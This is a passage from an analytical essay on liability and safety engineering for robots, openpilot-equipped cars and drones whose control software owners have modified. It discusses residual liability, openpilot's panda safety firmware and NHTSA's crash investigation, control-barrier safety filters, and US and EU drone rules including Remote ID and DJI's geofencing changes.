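- x and y are what the operator and the victim spend on care for each unit of activity.
- r is what the manufacturer invests in the robot, including safety research.
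- p(x, y) is the probability of an accident before accounting for that investment. It falls as people take more care.
- L is the loss in an accident.

The operator's care (x) is multiplied by the amount of use (w) because the operator has to take care every time the robot runs. Investment in a safer design (r) is not multiplied by w, since the design has to be developed only once.

In an illustrative case, each robot accident costs €50,000. The operator can halve the risk by spending €100 a year on supervision. The maker already spends €200 a year per robot on safety research, and doubling that would halve the risk again.

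| Precautions | Yearly accident risk | Expected harm | Cost of precautions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current research, careless operator | 2% | €1,000 | €200 | €1,200 |
| Current research, careful operator | 1% | €500 | €300 | €800 |
| Double research, careful operator | 0.5% | €250 | €500 | €750 |

A careless operator faces €1,000 a year in expected compensation, so spending €100 on supervision is worthwhile. Under an ordinary negligence rule, the careful operator then owes nothing, and the victims bear the remaining €500 unless they can prove a defect. The maker therefore has little reason to spend €200 on extra research. Under residual liability, the maker pays the €500, so the same €200 of research saves it €250.

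The rule can also make the safer robot cheaper, because research and compensation cost its maker €650 a year, compared with €700 for a competitor that skips the extra research. Operators pay for the remaining accidents through the purchase price, which discourages them from using robots for jobs that aren't worth the risk.

Replaceable software complicates this arrangement. Guerra and colleagues list software alterations among their examples of an operator's negligence, and they treat the manufacturer and the programmer as one body. Treating an alteration as negligence makes sense when an owner secretly removes a speed cap. But if every alteration counts as negligence, a university pays for every accident it causes, even if it uses the maker's own joint-level interface and has a protective frame and fence in place. The maker then has little reason to add an independent safety layer for such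 customers.

If the alteration does not count as negligence, the robot's maker pays for mistakes in a policy it didn't write. Suppose only the policy's author can halve the €500 in expected harm, again for €200. The author would do so if it had to pay the compensation, but has no reason to if the maker pays. The maker would probably raise the price or close the interface, as Calo feared.

The author's incentive can also disappear if the court cannot tell whose software caused the accident and splits the loss equally. Halving the harm costs €200 but then saves the author only €125 in compensation. The rule therefore works for modified robots only if courts can find out whose software was running.

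### Proving whose software was running

The source of a fault is often hard to establish. Calo points out that an investigator must separate hardware faults from software faults, and then faults in the operating system from those in an application, which may have many authors. In a later article, *The Need to Be Open*, he recalls that a team of NASA scientists took ten months to clear Toyota's software of causing sudden acceleration. Those cars ran Toyota's own software, whereas the G1 that kicked its operator in December 2025 may have been running both the buyer's routine and Unitree's balance controller.

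The new EU rules ease this burden for the injured person. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- The defendant fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product breaches mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm.
- The product obviously malfunctioned during foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances.

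A court must also presume a defect, or that the defect caused the harm, if the injured person shows that this is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. Defendants can rebut all of these presumptions. Under Calo's immunity, by contrast, an injured person who could not explain the accident would lose.

Suppose a humanoid at a show kicks a spectator for no apparent reason. A court could treat the kick as an obvious malfunction and presume that the robot was defective. The maker would then have to show that the defect probably arose after the sale, for instance because the organiser installed another company's policy without the maker's involvement. A trustworthy record of the installation would make this easy to show, so the directive gives makers a reason to keep such records.

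But defendants can disclose only the evidence they have. Users can turn off the Cyber Resilience Act's record of changes, and the Machinery Regulation's log of safety software has to go back only five years. An injured person may be able to claim for up to ten years after a robot goes on the market. For example, a control policy installed in the first year and still running in the seventh could cause an accident after its log entry has been deleted.

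After an injury, an investigator would need to know which program sent each joint command, which mode the robot was in and which limits were active, from a record that the customer's software could not overwrite. A list of installed versions might show that a customer's policy was on the robot, but not whether that policy or the maker's own controller moved the leg.

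## Cars running openpilot: safety limits kept apart from the learned model

Car owners have been replacing part of their vehicles' control software for about a decade. The US company comma.ai sells a $999 device with cameras and a computer, which owners mount on the windscreen and plug into the car's wiring. The device runs openpilot, an open-source program that takes over from the factory's driver assistance while the driver supervises. On some cars openpilot controls both steering and speed, according to *三人死亡，这家想做自动驾驶界“安卓”的公司被查* (2026), from the Chinese motor-industry outlet 汽车商业评论. On others it only steers, and the factory's adaptive cruise control still handles braking and the distance to the car ahead. By late 2026 the device worked with more than 350 models from 27 brands.

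comma.ai lets anyone change the learned model that drives the car. It relies on a small, separate program to limit what any such model can make the car do.

### The 2016 order and the open-source release

The hacker George Hotz founded comma.ai in 2015 and planned to sell its first product, the comma one, as an add-on kit. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), sent the company a letter and a special order (a formal demand for information) on 27 October 2016. NHTSA feared the product would "put the safety of your customers and other road users at risk", according to The Truth About Cars' *These Are The 15 Questions That Caused George Hotz to Cancel* (2016).

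The company had until 10 November to answer 15 questions, the first about how owners would install the device, or face a fine of $21,000 a day. The Truth About Cars' *Hotz Cancels Comma One Autonomous Driving Device After NHTSA Information Request* (2016) points out that NHTSA asked Hotz to delay the launch until he had answered, but did not ask him to cancel it. Fortune (2016) reported that NHTSA also warned it could prohibit sales if it found the device defective. Hotz cancelled the product the next day, complaining on Twitter that the regulator had opened with threats and made no attempt at dialogue.

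Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicle Company Shuts Down in Fear of Regulation* sides with NHTSA. It argues that the agency wanted the same assurance of safety from comma.ai as from the rest of the industry, although having to sign the answers under oath may have scared Hotz off. The fine was for failing to answer, so a company with good test results could have sent them in.

NHTSA also told Hotz in the letter that it would consider the company a manufacturer of motor vehicle equipment, according to Transport Topics. A business that sells a device to steer other companies' cars therefore has a manufacturer's duties for that device.

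About a month later, comma.ai published its driving software for free as openpilot. The company now sells the hardware, and owners choose which version of the software to install by entering a web address during setup. They can enter the address of another developer's version just as easily.

### A small program between the model and the car

The driving model is a trained network. For the release described in *openpilot 0.11* (2026), comma.ai trained a large network to simulate driving, using 2.5 million minutes (more than 40,000 hours) of recorded video, and then trained a much smaller policy inside that simulation. Earlier models learned in a hand-coded simulator that could show only small changes of speed, and they did not reliably choose a reasonable speed on the highway. comma.ai says the new model reacts noticeably better around parked cars, but gives no figure.

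The policy's commands do not go straight to the car. A car's computers exchange messages over a shared network called the CAN bus, and openpilot can reach it only through the panda, a board with its own processor and safety firmware. comma.ai's *opendbc* and comma.ai's *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* describe how the firmware works:

1. When the panda powers up, it sends nothing to the car until the software selects a safety mode.
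2. It blocks control messages until the driver switches on cruise control.
3. While the system is engaged, it compares commands with fixed limits and blocks any that exceed them.
4. When the driver brakes or cancels cruise control, it blocks control messages again.

These steps enforce the two main requirements in comma.ai's *Safety*. The driver must always be able to retake control immediately by braking or pressing the cancel button, and the car must not change its path too quickly for the driver to react safely. comma.ai takes the steering and acceleration limits from two ISO standards. When steering as sharply as the limits allow, the car takes 0.9 seconds to move one metre sideways.

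Even within the limit, a badly wrong model could push the car to the edge of its lane quickly. A car 1.9 m wide in the middle of a 3.7 m lane has 0.9 m on each side, which it could cross in a little under 0.9 seconds. The limit gives a watchful driver a chance to respond but does little for one who is reading a message. The company therefore also requires driver monitoring, in which a camera checks whether the driver is paying attention.

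comma.ai says "none of openpilot's functional safety depends on the neural network". It invites users to alter the model, the tuning, the sensors and even the device, as long as they leave the panda's code and the driver monitoring alone.

The safety code is small enough to test in ways that would be impractical for the model. comma.ai runs tests for each supported type of car, and together they must execute every line of the code. It also uses mutation testing, which introduces deliberate errors into the code to see whether the tests catch them. Mutation testing used to take 45 minutes and now takes 30 seconds. Because the safety checks compare numbers with thresholds, the company can concentrate its tests just above and below each threshold. Someone still has to judge whether the limits are right, because the tests only check whether the code enforces them.

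Part of the protection comes from the carmaker, even though its engineers have never tested the third-party software. comma.ai tells developers to use only the messages that the carmaker designed for driver assistance, because the car has its own safety limits on how it responds to them.

### How comma.ai treats modified versions

Developers have published many modified versions of openpilot, known as forks. comma.ai tells these developers not to disable or weaken driver monitoring or the checks on excessive steering and acceleration. A fork that changes the safety code may not use the openpilot trademark. It must also keep the full set of safety tests, add any that its changes require, and pass them all. If a fork breaks these rules, comma.ai bans both its developer and its users from the company's servers.

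Some forks help enforce the rules. sunnypilot's *Prohibited Safety Modifications* says violators will be banned from both sunnypilot's and comma.ai's channels. It forbids, for instance, any change that makes the car resume automatic acceleration or braking when the driver releases the brake pedal.

comma.ai has also sent at least one developer a legal threat. In a forum post, roxasthenobody98, in *Sent C&D on MIT Licensed Code*, quotes a letter in which the company demanded an end to the use of its name and promised to "pursue all available remedies" if the developer's work harmed anyone. The developer removed the trademarks and kept the code, arguing that the company had no other claim. The MIT licence does allow people to copy and alter the code.

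These measures discourage dangerous forks but cannot prevent them. A fork can continue under another name, and the car can drive without comma.ai's servers. The release firmware leaves out some of the most permissive modes, such as one that allows all output, but *opendbc* explains that users can enable them by compiling and installing their own build. The owner of a comma device can replace both the policy and the safety limits, whereas a policy developer with an administrator account on a Franka arm cannot loosen the limits.

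### The crashes under investigation

On 21 September 2026, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of openpilot and the last three generations of comma.ai's hardware, about 30,000 devices. *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the agency listed five crashes into stopped or slow-moving vehicles, in which three people died and 11 were injured. NHTSA confirmed that the comma system was on or engaged in several of them. Its early review suggested that openpilot "may not have adequately detected or responded to the in-lane vehicles".

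In February 2026, a Toyota RAV4 in Louisiana hit an empty police car stopped in the left lane with its warning lights on, killing two of the Toyota's rear passengers. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *第三方后装智驾闯大祸* (2026) that the Toyota's device had FrogPilot, a third-party fork of openpilot. In its own crash report, comma.ai also said the device appears to have been running third-party software.

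The panda's limits would not have prevented this kind of crash even if they worked perfectly. They stop the model from steering, accelerating or braking too hard, but these cars apparently did too little. comma.ai deliberately caps how hard openpilot can brake. The cap makes a rear-end collision less likely when the model brakes for an obstacle that isn't there, but it also rules out a full emergency stop. The company lists automatic emergency braking only as a longer-term goal.

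comma.ai did identify the hazard. comma.ai's *Limitations* warns that openpilot may not steer to avoid stopped vehicles, pedestrians or other objects, and the company leaves these to the driver. Its safety argument is that "doing nothing is always a safe option", which holds only if the driver is ready to act. NHTSA's summary of the investigation quotes comma.ai's advertising, including the promise of "hands free driving for the car you already have". The company's instructions require an alert driver, but its advertising encourages people to relax.

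It is not yet clear what the software did in each crash. As 汽车商业评论 notes, a device can be switched on without controlling the car. On models where openpilot only steers, the factory cruise control may have been the system that failed to brake. It is also unknown whether the driver in the Louisiana crash, which killed two people, was using a version of FrogPilot with changed safety code. If the safety code was unchanged, comma.ai's limits may have worked as designed.

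NHTSA named openpilot as well as the devices in its investigation, which shows that software can be investigated even when it is given away. The agency has not found a defect, and a preliminary evaluation can end without a recall.

### Runtime assurance

Engineers call this general approach runtime assurance. A simple component that people can check thoroughly monitors a complex one that they can't, and overrides it when necessary. Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) describes an influential version, in which a sophisticated controller runs the machine while it behaves well, and a simpler, more reliable one takes over before the machine reaches a state the simpler one couldn't recover from. The monitored speed limit on an industrial arm works on the same principle, but it stops the arm instead of switching to a second controller.

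openpilot's firmware either passes a command or blocks it. A safety filter corrects the command instead, changing it as little as possible. At each moment, it solves this problem:

minimise ‖u − u_π‖² over u, subject to dh/dt ≥ −α h

- u_π is the command from the policy.
- u is the command the filter sends to the robot.
- h is a safety measure that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the edge of safety, such as the distance to a person minus a minimum gap.
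- dh/dt is how fast h changes, which depends on u.
- α is a constant, in units of "per second", that sets how quickly the robot may use up its margin.

A control barrier function is a function h that the robot can always keep from falling too fast. The permitted rate of fall shrinks along with h, so the robot can move freely far from danger and must slow down as it gets closer.

Suppose a robot must stay at least 0.5 m from an object, so h is the distance minus 0.5 m. If α is 2 per second, the approach speed may not exceed 2 × (distance − 0.5) m/s. The policy keeps outputting 1.5 m/s.

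| Distance | Highest approach speed allowed | Policy's command | Command sent to the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m | 2.0 m/s | 1.5 m/s | 1.5 m/s |
| 1.0 m | 1.0 m/s | 1.5 m/s | 1.0 m/s |
| 0.8 m | 0.6 m/s | 1.5 m/s | 0.6 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0 m/s | 1.5 m/s | 0 m/s |

The filter does not change the policy's commands until the robot is 1.25 m from the object. If the policy also commands sideways motion at 0.5 m/s, the filter reduces only the motion towards the object, because that is the smallest change that satisfies the limit.

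Like the monitored speed limit on an industrial arm, the filter works the same way whatever policy is running. But the guarantee holds only if the robot can follow the corrected command. To stay on the limit at 2.0 m/s, the robot has to slow down at 2 × 2.0 = 4 m/s². A heavy robot that can brake at only 1 m/s² needs 2 m to stop from that speed, so if it starts braking 1.5 m away, it hits the object at 1.0 m/s. Whoever chooses α must therefore know how hard the robot can brake.

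### Filters around learned robot policies

Researchers have begun to put such filters around vision-language-action models. *VLSA* (2025) presents AEGIS, a layer based on control barrier functions that corrects an existing model's actions. The paper reports that AEGIS improved the obstacle avoidance rate by 59.16% and the task success rate by 17.25% on SafeLIBERO, a version of the LIBERO tasks with obstacles that the arm has to avoid.

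The restriction improved performance, probably because an arm that knocks something over often fails its task as well. This is encouraging for buyers who cannot retrain a policy, since the layer works with the model they already have. But the result comes from a benchmark built around collisions, and the layer can only steer around obstacles it has located correctly.

Other hazards are much harder to express as a distance. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025), Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy wanted a Franka Research 3 arm to lift an open bag without spilling its contents. It is hard to write a formula, in terms of joint angles, for when the bag is about to spill, so they trained a network to predict what the camera would see next, labelled examples of failure, and computed which situations would lead to a spill whatever the arm did.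 The resulting filter could override a learned policy or a person controlling the arm remotely.

This covers a hazard that the simpler filter would miss, but the component that overrides the policy is also a learned model. Its developers cannot test it line by line as comma.ai tests the panda's code, and it may fail in unfamiliar surroundings, just like the policy it supervises. An installer could use a conventional filter for force, speed and distance, with a learned one above it for spills and breakages.

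### Where filters fail

A filter relies on measurements that can be wrong. Suppose the sensor in the example reads 0.4 m too far. At a true distance of 0.8 m, the filter allows 1.4 m/s instead of 0.6, and it does not stop the robot until the gap is 0.1 m. Adding the largest likely error to the minimum gap corrects for this, but leaves the robot less space to work in. No margin helps if the sensor misses an object altogether, because the formula then has no distance to use. A policy and a filter that share one camera can also both fail when the sun shines into it.

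A safety filter also protects only against hazards that someone thought of in advance. A filter that keeps a gripper away from people does not stop it from putting a hot pan on a plastic tray. openpilot's firmware limits excessive steering and acceleration, hazards its developers foresaw and documented. They also foresaw the hazard of stopped cars, but made the driver responsible for it.

Sometimes no permitted command is safe. If a person walks towards the robot in the example at 1.6 m/s, the gap closes even while the robot stands still. At 1.5 m the robot may advance at only 0.4 m/s, at 1.3 m it must stop, and at 0.8 m it must back away at 1.0 m/s, which it cannot do if there is a wall behind it. The filter's designer has to choose in advance what the robot does in that case, such as stopping and limiting the force of the contact.

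Stopping can make a two-legged robot fall, so its filter needs its own balance controller and is no longer very simple. The problem is milder for a car, which stays upright without help but can cause a crash by stopping in a fast lane.

### Who answers for the limits

A separate safety layer gives someone a duty that can be stated precisely. Whoever writes the limits has to list the hazards covered, justify the numbers, show that the code enforces them, and state any assumptions about sensors, braking and the people involved. A regulator or an expert witness could check each of these without understanding the learned model. Whoever guards the limits has to control who can change them and record any changes. On an industrial arm, the manufacturer supplies the safety functions and the integrator sets them. With openpilot, comma.ai does most of both jobs, although its licence and its instructions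 for custom builds let any owner undo that work.

The panda blocks commands that would jerk the wheel, so someone who trains a new driving model for openpilot need not prove that the model will never send one. They should still disclose known failures, leave the panda's limits intact, and say if the model requires more of the driver than the original did.

How much the limits reduce a third-party developer's duty depends on which hazards they leave out. If a robot arm moves slowly behind a scanner and its gripper cannot throw anything, a bad picking policy mostly wastes time. In a car, comma.ai's limits leave the model and the driver responsible for noticing a stationary police car. The developer of a fork that brakes later than openpilot could therefore bear much of the blame for a crash, even without having changed the safety code.

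A developer who does change the safety code takes on the larger duty for that version. comma.ai's rules for forks reflect this by requiring the developer to rerun the tests and stop using the openpilot name. But the rules do not ensure that an injured person can collect damages, because a volunteer who publishes a fork may have no money. comma.ai is the easier target for a lawsuit, since it sells the device and knows that its customers run forks on it.

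comma.ai could reply that openness has made its limits better, because outsiders can inspect the safety code and report mistakes. It could also lock only the panda's firmware and leave the rest open, although owners determined to change the limits might then build their own hardware. Neither reply answers the question that the five crashes raise about the driver. The company designed its limits for someone who watches the road at all times, and it advertised the product as hands-free. If NHTSA decides that comma.ai should have expected many drivers to stop watching, the defect could lie in that assumption, even if the panda never let a single forbidden command through.

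## Drones: rules that put the duty on the operator

comma.ai leaves stopped cars to an attentive driver. Drone law also relies on the person in control, but it backs that person up with tests, registration, broadcast identification and rules that keep most flights away from people. The person flying is responsible for the drone whoever wrote its software. The EU Machinery Regulation excludes aircraft, so its test for who becomes the manufacturer does not apply to a drone with new firmware.

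### The pilot's duties in the United States

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates drones in the US. Its main rules for drones under 55 pounds (25 kg) are in *Part 107—Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Electronic Code of Federal Regulations, 2016). A separate law covers qualifying recreational flights. On every Part 107 flight, one person is the remote pilot in command and is "directly responsible" for the operation. The pilot needs a certificate, which normally requires passing a knowledge test.

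The pilot must check before each flight that the drone is safe to fly. The pilot must also ensure that the drone would pose no undue hazard to anyone after a loss of control "for any reason", including a bug in downloaded flight software. Inspecting a drone on the ground can't reveal every bug, so the practical way to comply is to fly where a falling drone would not hurt anyone.

Other rules put duties on the pilot. The pilot or an observer must keep the drone in sight, the drone must normally stay below 400 feet, and the pilot needs permission to enter controlled airspace around airports. Most small drones need no government approval of their design, so changing their software cannot invalidate an approval. Part 107 places no duties on a volunteer who writes autopilot code.

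The rules are stricter for flights over people who are neither involved in the operation nor sheltered from a falling drone. For these flights, the drone must fit one of four categories.

| Category | Main condition for the drone | Effect of new control software |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weighs 0.55 pounds (250 g) or less and has no exposed blades that would cut skin | Usually none |
| 2 | Would injure a person less than a rigid object transferring 11 foot-pounds (15 J) | May end eligibility |
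| 3 | Passes the same test at 25 foot-pounds (34 J), and stays away from open-air crowds | May end eligibility |
| 4 | Has an airworthiness certificate | Someone qualified must make the change by an accepted method and record it |

For Categories 2 and 3, whoever declares that the drone complies must also tell pilots which modifications keep it eligible. This avoids much of the dispute over whether a maker "foresaw" a change under the Machinery Regulation. If new firmware is not among the listed modifications, the pilot has no assurance that the drone still qualifies. A company that modifies drones can test them and submit its own declaration.

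Software can affect eligibility in ways an owner might not notice. A 1 kg drone gains 15 J of kinetic energy by falling 1.5 metres. Its maker might therefore add a parachute that slows it to 5 m/s, which limits its kinetic energy to 12.5 J. If the autopilot releases the parachute, an owner who replaces the autopilot may lose that protection without touching the parachute.

The FAA is also preparing rules, called Part 108, for routine flights beyond the pilot's sight. According to Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, the agency published a proposal in August 2025 and has until 7 December 2026 to issue the final version, which was still under federal review on 3 December. Under the proposal, some crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position would have to give way to drones. A pilot who cannot see the drone depends more on its software to avoid other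 aircraft, so an untested change to that software is more dangerous.

### Remote ID and the ban on disabling it

Remote ID works like a licence plate that a drone broadcasts by radio. At least once a second, the drone sends a serial number or session ID, its position and speed, and the position of whoever is controlling it. The FAA's *Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021) gave manufacturers until September 2022 to comply and operators until September 2023.

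The FAA's *Part 89—Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021) sets out the manufacturer's duties. The drone must test its Remote ID before take-off and be unable to take off unless it is broadcasting. Its design must make tampering harder. The manufacturer must also commission regular independent audits, and tell the FAA and the public within 15 days of learning of a defect that makes the drone non-compliant.

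To make tampering harder, an industry standard required manufacturers to hide certain settings from users, but the FAA decided in 2022 that this was not enough and added its own requirements, according to Avionics News' *Remote identification of unmanned aircraft* (2022).

eCFR's *Subpart B—Operating Requirement* sets out the operator's duties. A person may fly a drone with built-in Remote ID only if the equipment works and nobody has disabled it. If the broadcast stops in flight, the pilot must land as soon as practicable. These rules apply whether the pilot switched off the broadcast, bought the drone with it already disabled or installed firmware that disabled it as a side effect.

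An owner whose drone has no built-in Remote ID can attach a separate broadcast module, or fly at a site the FAA has recognised for a club or school. Rupprecht Law, a firm that specialises in drones, explains that drones weighing 0.55 pounds or less need Remote ID only when they fly under rules that require registration. Part 107 requires registration, but recreational flights may not need it.

Most US drone rules concern what a drone does in the air, but the FAA also in effect prohibits owners from disabling one software function, Remote ID. An owner who removes a drone's built-in height limit does not break the 400-foot rule until the drone flies too high. But if the owner disables a required Remote ID function, the drone may not be flown at all, even low over an empty field, unless an exception applies.

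### Class labels in the European Union

The EU has separate regulations for selling drones and for flying them. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2019) covers flying and divides flights into three categories by risk. Flights in the open category need no prior permission, but the drone must weigh less than 25 kg. Flights in the specific category need an authorisation or a declaration. The certified category requires both the drone and its operator to be certified.

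Most new drones for the open category carry a class label, from C0 for the lightest to C4. The labels have applied since 1 January 2024, according to the trade publication Unmanned Airspace. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, states that a C1 drone must weigh less than 900 g or transfer less than 80 J to a person's head if it hits at terminal velocity.

An altered drone can lose the permissions of its class even if it still carries the class label. The rules for flying close to people require a C1 drone to bear the label and meet the requirements of the class. The pilot must also keep remote identification active and up to date, along with geo-awareness, which warns of restricted areas. If new firmware disables geo-awareness, the owner loses the C1 permissions. Removing a built-in height limit could have the same result, because the class requirements include one.

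An altered drone's old label might mislead a buyer or a police officer. EASA's *Drone Class Identification Labels and Information Notices* states that nobody may affix markings likely to mislead people about a label's meaning. That wording clearly covers a fake label, but it may not cover a genuine one left on after the drone is altered.

The owner might argue that the altered drone is now "privately built". Privately built drones are outside the product rules (EUR-Lex, 2025) but may still fly in the open category. However, the term suits a drone assembled at home better than a factory-made one with new firmware.

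Even if the argument succeeds, a privately built drone may fly close to people only if it weighs less than 250 g and has a maximum speed below 19 m/s. Heavier or faster ones must stay at least 150 metres from residential, commercial, industrial and recreational areas. Because of the speed limit, a software change alone can affect where a homemade drone may fly. A 249 g drone has about 45 J of kinetic energy at 19 m/s. If its builder loads firmware that allows 25 m/s, it can reach 78 J and must stay 150 metres from those areas.

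The remaining option is the specific category. Under EASA's *FAQ n.135906* (2022), the operator must show that the drone meets the technical requirements in the flight's authorisation. For lower-risk flights, the authority may accept a class label as evidence, but an operator who has changed the control software will probably need tests of the new version.

The European Commission says it published its first guide to the product rules in May 2026. It has also drafted wider duties to report drone safety incidents. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on draft implementing regulation establishing UAS-specific safety occurrences* (2026) says the draft focuses on operators whose drones need a design certificate or declaration, and on organisations flying in specially managed airspace. The reports would therefore probably reveal little about drones that hobbyists have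 altered.

### Open autopilots and closed drones

ArduPilot and PX4 are open-source autopilots, software that keeps a drone stable and follows a pilot's commands or a planned route. Anyone can change the code and load it onto a compatible flight-control board. The owner also sets limits, such as a maximum height, and chooses what the drone does if it loses radio contact. Loading software is an ordinary part of building such a drone, so the drone may never have had a manufacturer's version of the software.

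The builder of such a drone is also its integrator and often its pilot. US law exempts individuals from the manufacturer's Remote ID duties if they built the drone "solely for education or recreation". The pilot must still use a broadcast module or fly at a recognised site, unless the drone is light enough to be exempt from Remote ID. The exemption for builders does not cover someone who builds an identical drone to inspect roofs for money. Read literally, the rules require that person to build in Remote ID and commission audits like any other manufacturer.

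A company that sells drones with an open autopilot has a harder engineering problem, because the drone must not take off without a Remote ID broadcast and the autopilot normally decides whether the motors start. The company can put the transmitter on a separate circuit that customers cannot easily alter, but replacing the autopilot may still remove the take-off check. The company could let the transmitter's circuit cut power to the motors before take-off if there is no broadcast. That circuit would then be a small independent safety layer, like the panda in a car running openpilot.

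The Chinese company DJI, the world's largest drone maker, keeps its flight software closed, but some owners have altered the limits on where and how high their drones fly, much as owners of robot dogs have unlocked joint commands. DJI also offers developer kits that let customers write their own programs. Its *Release of Liability* requires users of its beta kit to give up claims against the company and excludes all warranty coverage, even if the kit itself malfunctions.

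The pilot has the same duty to avoid endangering people whether the drone runs PX4 or altered DJI firmware. A PX4 user can read the code and look up what each limit does, but a DJI owner who installs altered firmware from a stranger may know only that it removes one limit, which makes it harder to judge whether the drone is safe to fly.

### How DJI replaced no-fly zones with warnings

DJI introduced its location limits voluntarily in 2013. In January 2015, after one of its drones crashed at the White House, DJI released an update to block flights over Washington and around more than 10,000 airports. Most owners could decline the update and would miss only later features, according to Fortune's *Drone maker disables flights over Washington DC after White House crash* (2015). Later that year, DJI let verified users unlock some areas themselves (Fortune, 2015).

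According to Hunterbrook's *China's DJI, World's Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports*, a drone inside one of DJI's no-fly zones could not take off. A drone that reached the edge of a zone in flight slowed down and hovered, and one that got inside landed automatically. DJI has since replaced these blocks with warnings that the pilot can dismiss.

| When the change began | Where |
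|---|---|
| January 2024 | The UK, Switzerland and eight EU countries, including France and Germany |
| June 2024 | Estonia, Finland and Luxembourg |
| January 2025 | The remaining EU countries and the United States |
| November 2025 | All other markets |

In Europe, DJI (2024) linked the change to rules requiring manufacturers to let users download and display official maps of restricted areas. The US change took effect on 13 January 2025, according to DJI (2025). DJI (2025) announced the worldwide change and said that in early 2026 it would also close its service for unlocking zones.

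DJI mainly argued that the operator is responsible for obeying the rules. It wrote that regulators had more than a decade to require automatic blocks but chose Remote ID, training and digital flight permissions instead. The FAA confirmed that it does not require manufacturers to install such blocks. According to DroneXL (2025), Adam Welsh, DJI's head of global policy, compared drones to Cessna light aircraft, which do not stop their pilots from entering restricted areas.

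The comparison omits that, unlike most small drones, a Cessna has a government-approved design and a pilot with far more training. Someone can buy a drone in a shop and fly it the same afternoon without knowing that a nearby hospital has a helipad.

DJI also had practical reasons. Its zones did not always match official maps, and about half of US urban areas are in controlled airspace. A roof inspector could get instant permission from the FAA and then have to wait for DJI to unlock the drone. DJI had no documented case of such a delay causing a death, but its public safety integration director, Wayne Baker, described the search for a missing autistic child in bad weather, when rescuers had no time to apply for an unlock.

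These complaints are a better argument for faster unlocking than for removing the blocks. DJI could have used official maps, accepted the FAA's digital permission as an unlock code and given emergency services permanent access, while still blocking pilots without permission. These changes would have required cooperation from aviation authorities in many countries and ongoing maintenance by DJI.

Welsh also argued that the blocks were "never going to stop a bad actor", because users could get around them. He pointed out that French and American manufacturers had no such zones, according to Videomaker's *DJI explains why it dropped no-fly zones*. The blocks could still help people who would otherwise fly into restricted areas by mistake. Brendan Schulman, who used to run DJI's policy work, said there was "substantial evidence" that automatic limits had contributed significantly to aviation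 safety, according to Popular Science's *New DJI drone policy could fuel even more conspiracy theories*. He was most worried about pilots who know little about airspace restrictions.

DJI answered that it had seen no evidence of increased risk in Europe after a year of warnings. Neither statement included figures. Schulman's argument is more persuasive when applied to beginners, who benefit most from a default that stops them, while DJI's is stronger when applied to professionals who already have permission.

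Critics also doubted that Remote ID could replace the blocks. Commercial UAV News' *Understanding and Contextualizing the DJI Drones GEO System Updates* disputes DJI's claim that Remote ID makes enforcement much easier. Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones in* points out that DJI also removed the location limits from drones under 250 g, which can fly with Remote ID switched off. Even a working broadcast helps only if someone nearby receives it, and the drone may already be over a runway by then.

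Removing the blocks does not necessarily protect DJI from lawsuits. Someone hurt by a drone in a former no-fly zone could cite the old system as proof that a safer design was practical. DJI would reply that the pilot ignored both the law and a warning on the screen.

### What the incidents show

The best-documented recent collision happened while DJI's US blocks were still in force. On 9 January 2025, a DJI Mini hit a firefighting plane over the Palisades Fire in Los Angeles and damaged its wing. The FAA had temporarily closed the airspace to drones. Hunterbrook explains that a drone needed an internet connection before take-off to receive new temporary restrictions, so the blocks could fail to cover an emergency closure like this one.

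The pilot received 14 days in prison and 30 days of home detention, and had to pay $156,000, according to DroneDJ's *DJI’s global drone geofencing update puts pilots in charge* (2025). There is no report that anyone had altered the drone. An alteration would not have excused the pilot, because the airspace was closed to every drone without permission. Investigators in the robot incidents described earlier could not assign blame as easily without knowing whose software was running.

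No public statistics appear to separate accidents involving altered drones from other drone accidents. Under Part 107, a pilot must report a flight that causes serious injury, loss of consciousness or more than $500 of damage to other people's property. The rule does not specifically require the pilot to identify the drone's software. A drone can also violate closed airspace without causing reportable harm.

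Counts of drone sightings are larger but even less useful here. US agencies received more than 5,000 drone reports within a few weeks in late 2024, but many of the objects were probably aeroplanes, satellites or planets. *No Drone Zones* (Ricci, 2022) reports that the drone sightings that closed London's Gatwick airport in 2018 disrupted more than 1,000 flights and 140,000 people. Police never identified a culprit, so nobody knows whether a drone was involved or what software it ran.

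Regulators therefore have little evidence on whether altered software makes drones more dangerous in practice. The absence of known cases is mildly reassuring, but nobody has been counting them. The FAA could easily start by adding a question about firmware to its accident form.

### What a walking robot lacks

Operator duties work for drones partly because pilots can usually follow them easily. There is plenty of empty airspace, most flights are short, and someone is supposed to be watching the drone. None of these conditions holds for a robot used in its owner's home.

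| What supports the operator's duty | Small drone | Walking robot at home | Walking robot in the street |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Required for many flights | None | At most a local permit |
| Identification during use | Radio broadcast | None | Usually none |
| Limits on location | Controlled airspace, height limits, few flights over people | People live within its reach | Pedestrians pass within its reach |
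| Training | A test for many pilots | None | Usually none |
| Supervision | A pilot or observer watches | The owner may be asleep | The owner may be elsewhere |

Distance from people is the most effective safeguard against unreliable drone software. Training helps a pilot avoid known dangers, and registration helps police find the pilot afterwards, but neither reduces the harm from a hidden fault, as flying over an empty field does. A humanoid robot in a home can't be kept that far from people, so even a careful owner could not guarantee compliance with a rule to ensure that it endangers nobody "for any reason".

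A householder could still have some duties, such as keeping children out of the room during the first test of a new walking policy. But the manufacturer, or whoever replaced the robot's safety functions, would have to build much of the protection into the robot itself. Drone law takes a similar approach to flights over people. The pilot remains responsible, but for drones above the lightest category, someone must also show that the drone meets a limit on injury or has an airworthiness certificate.

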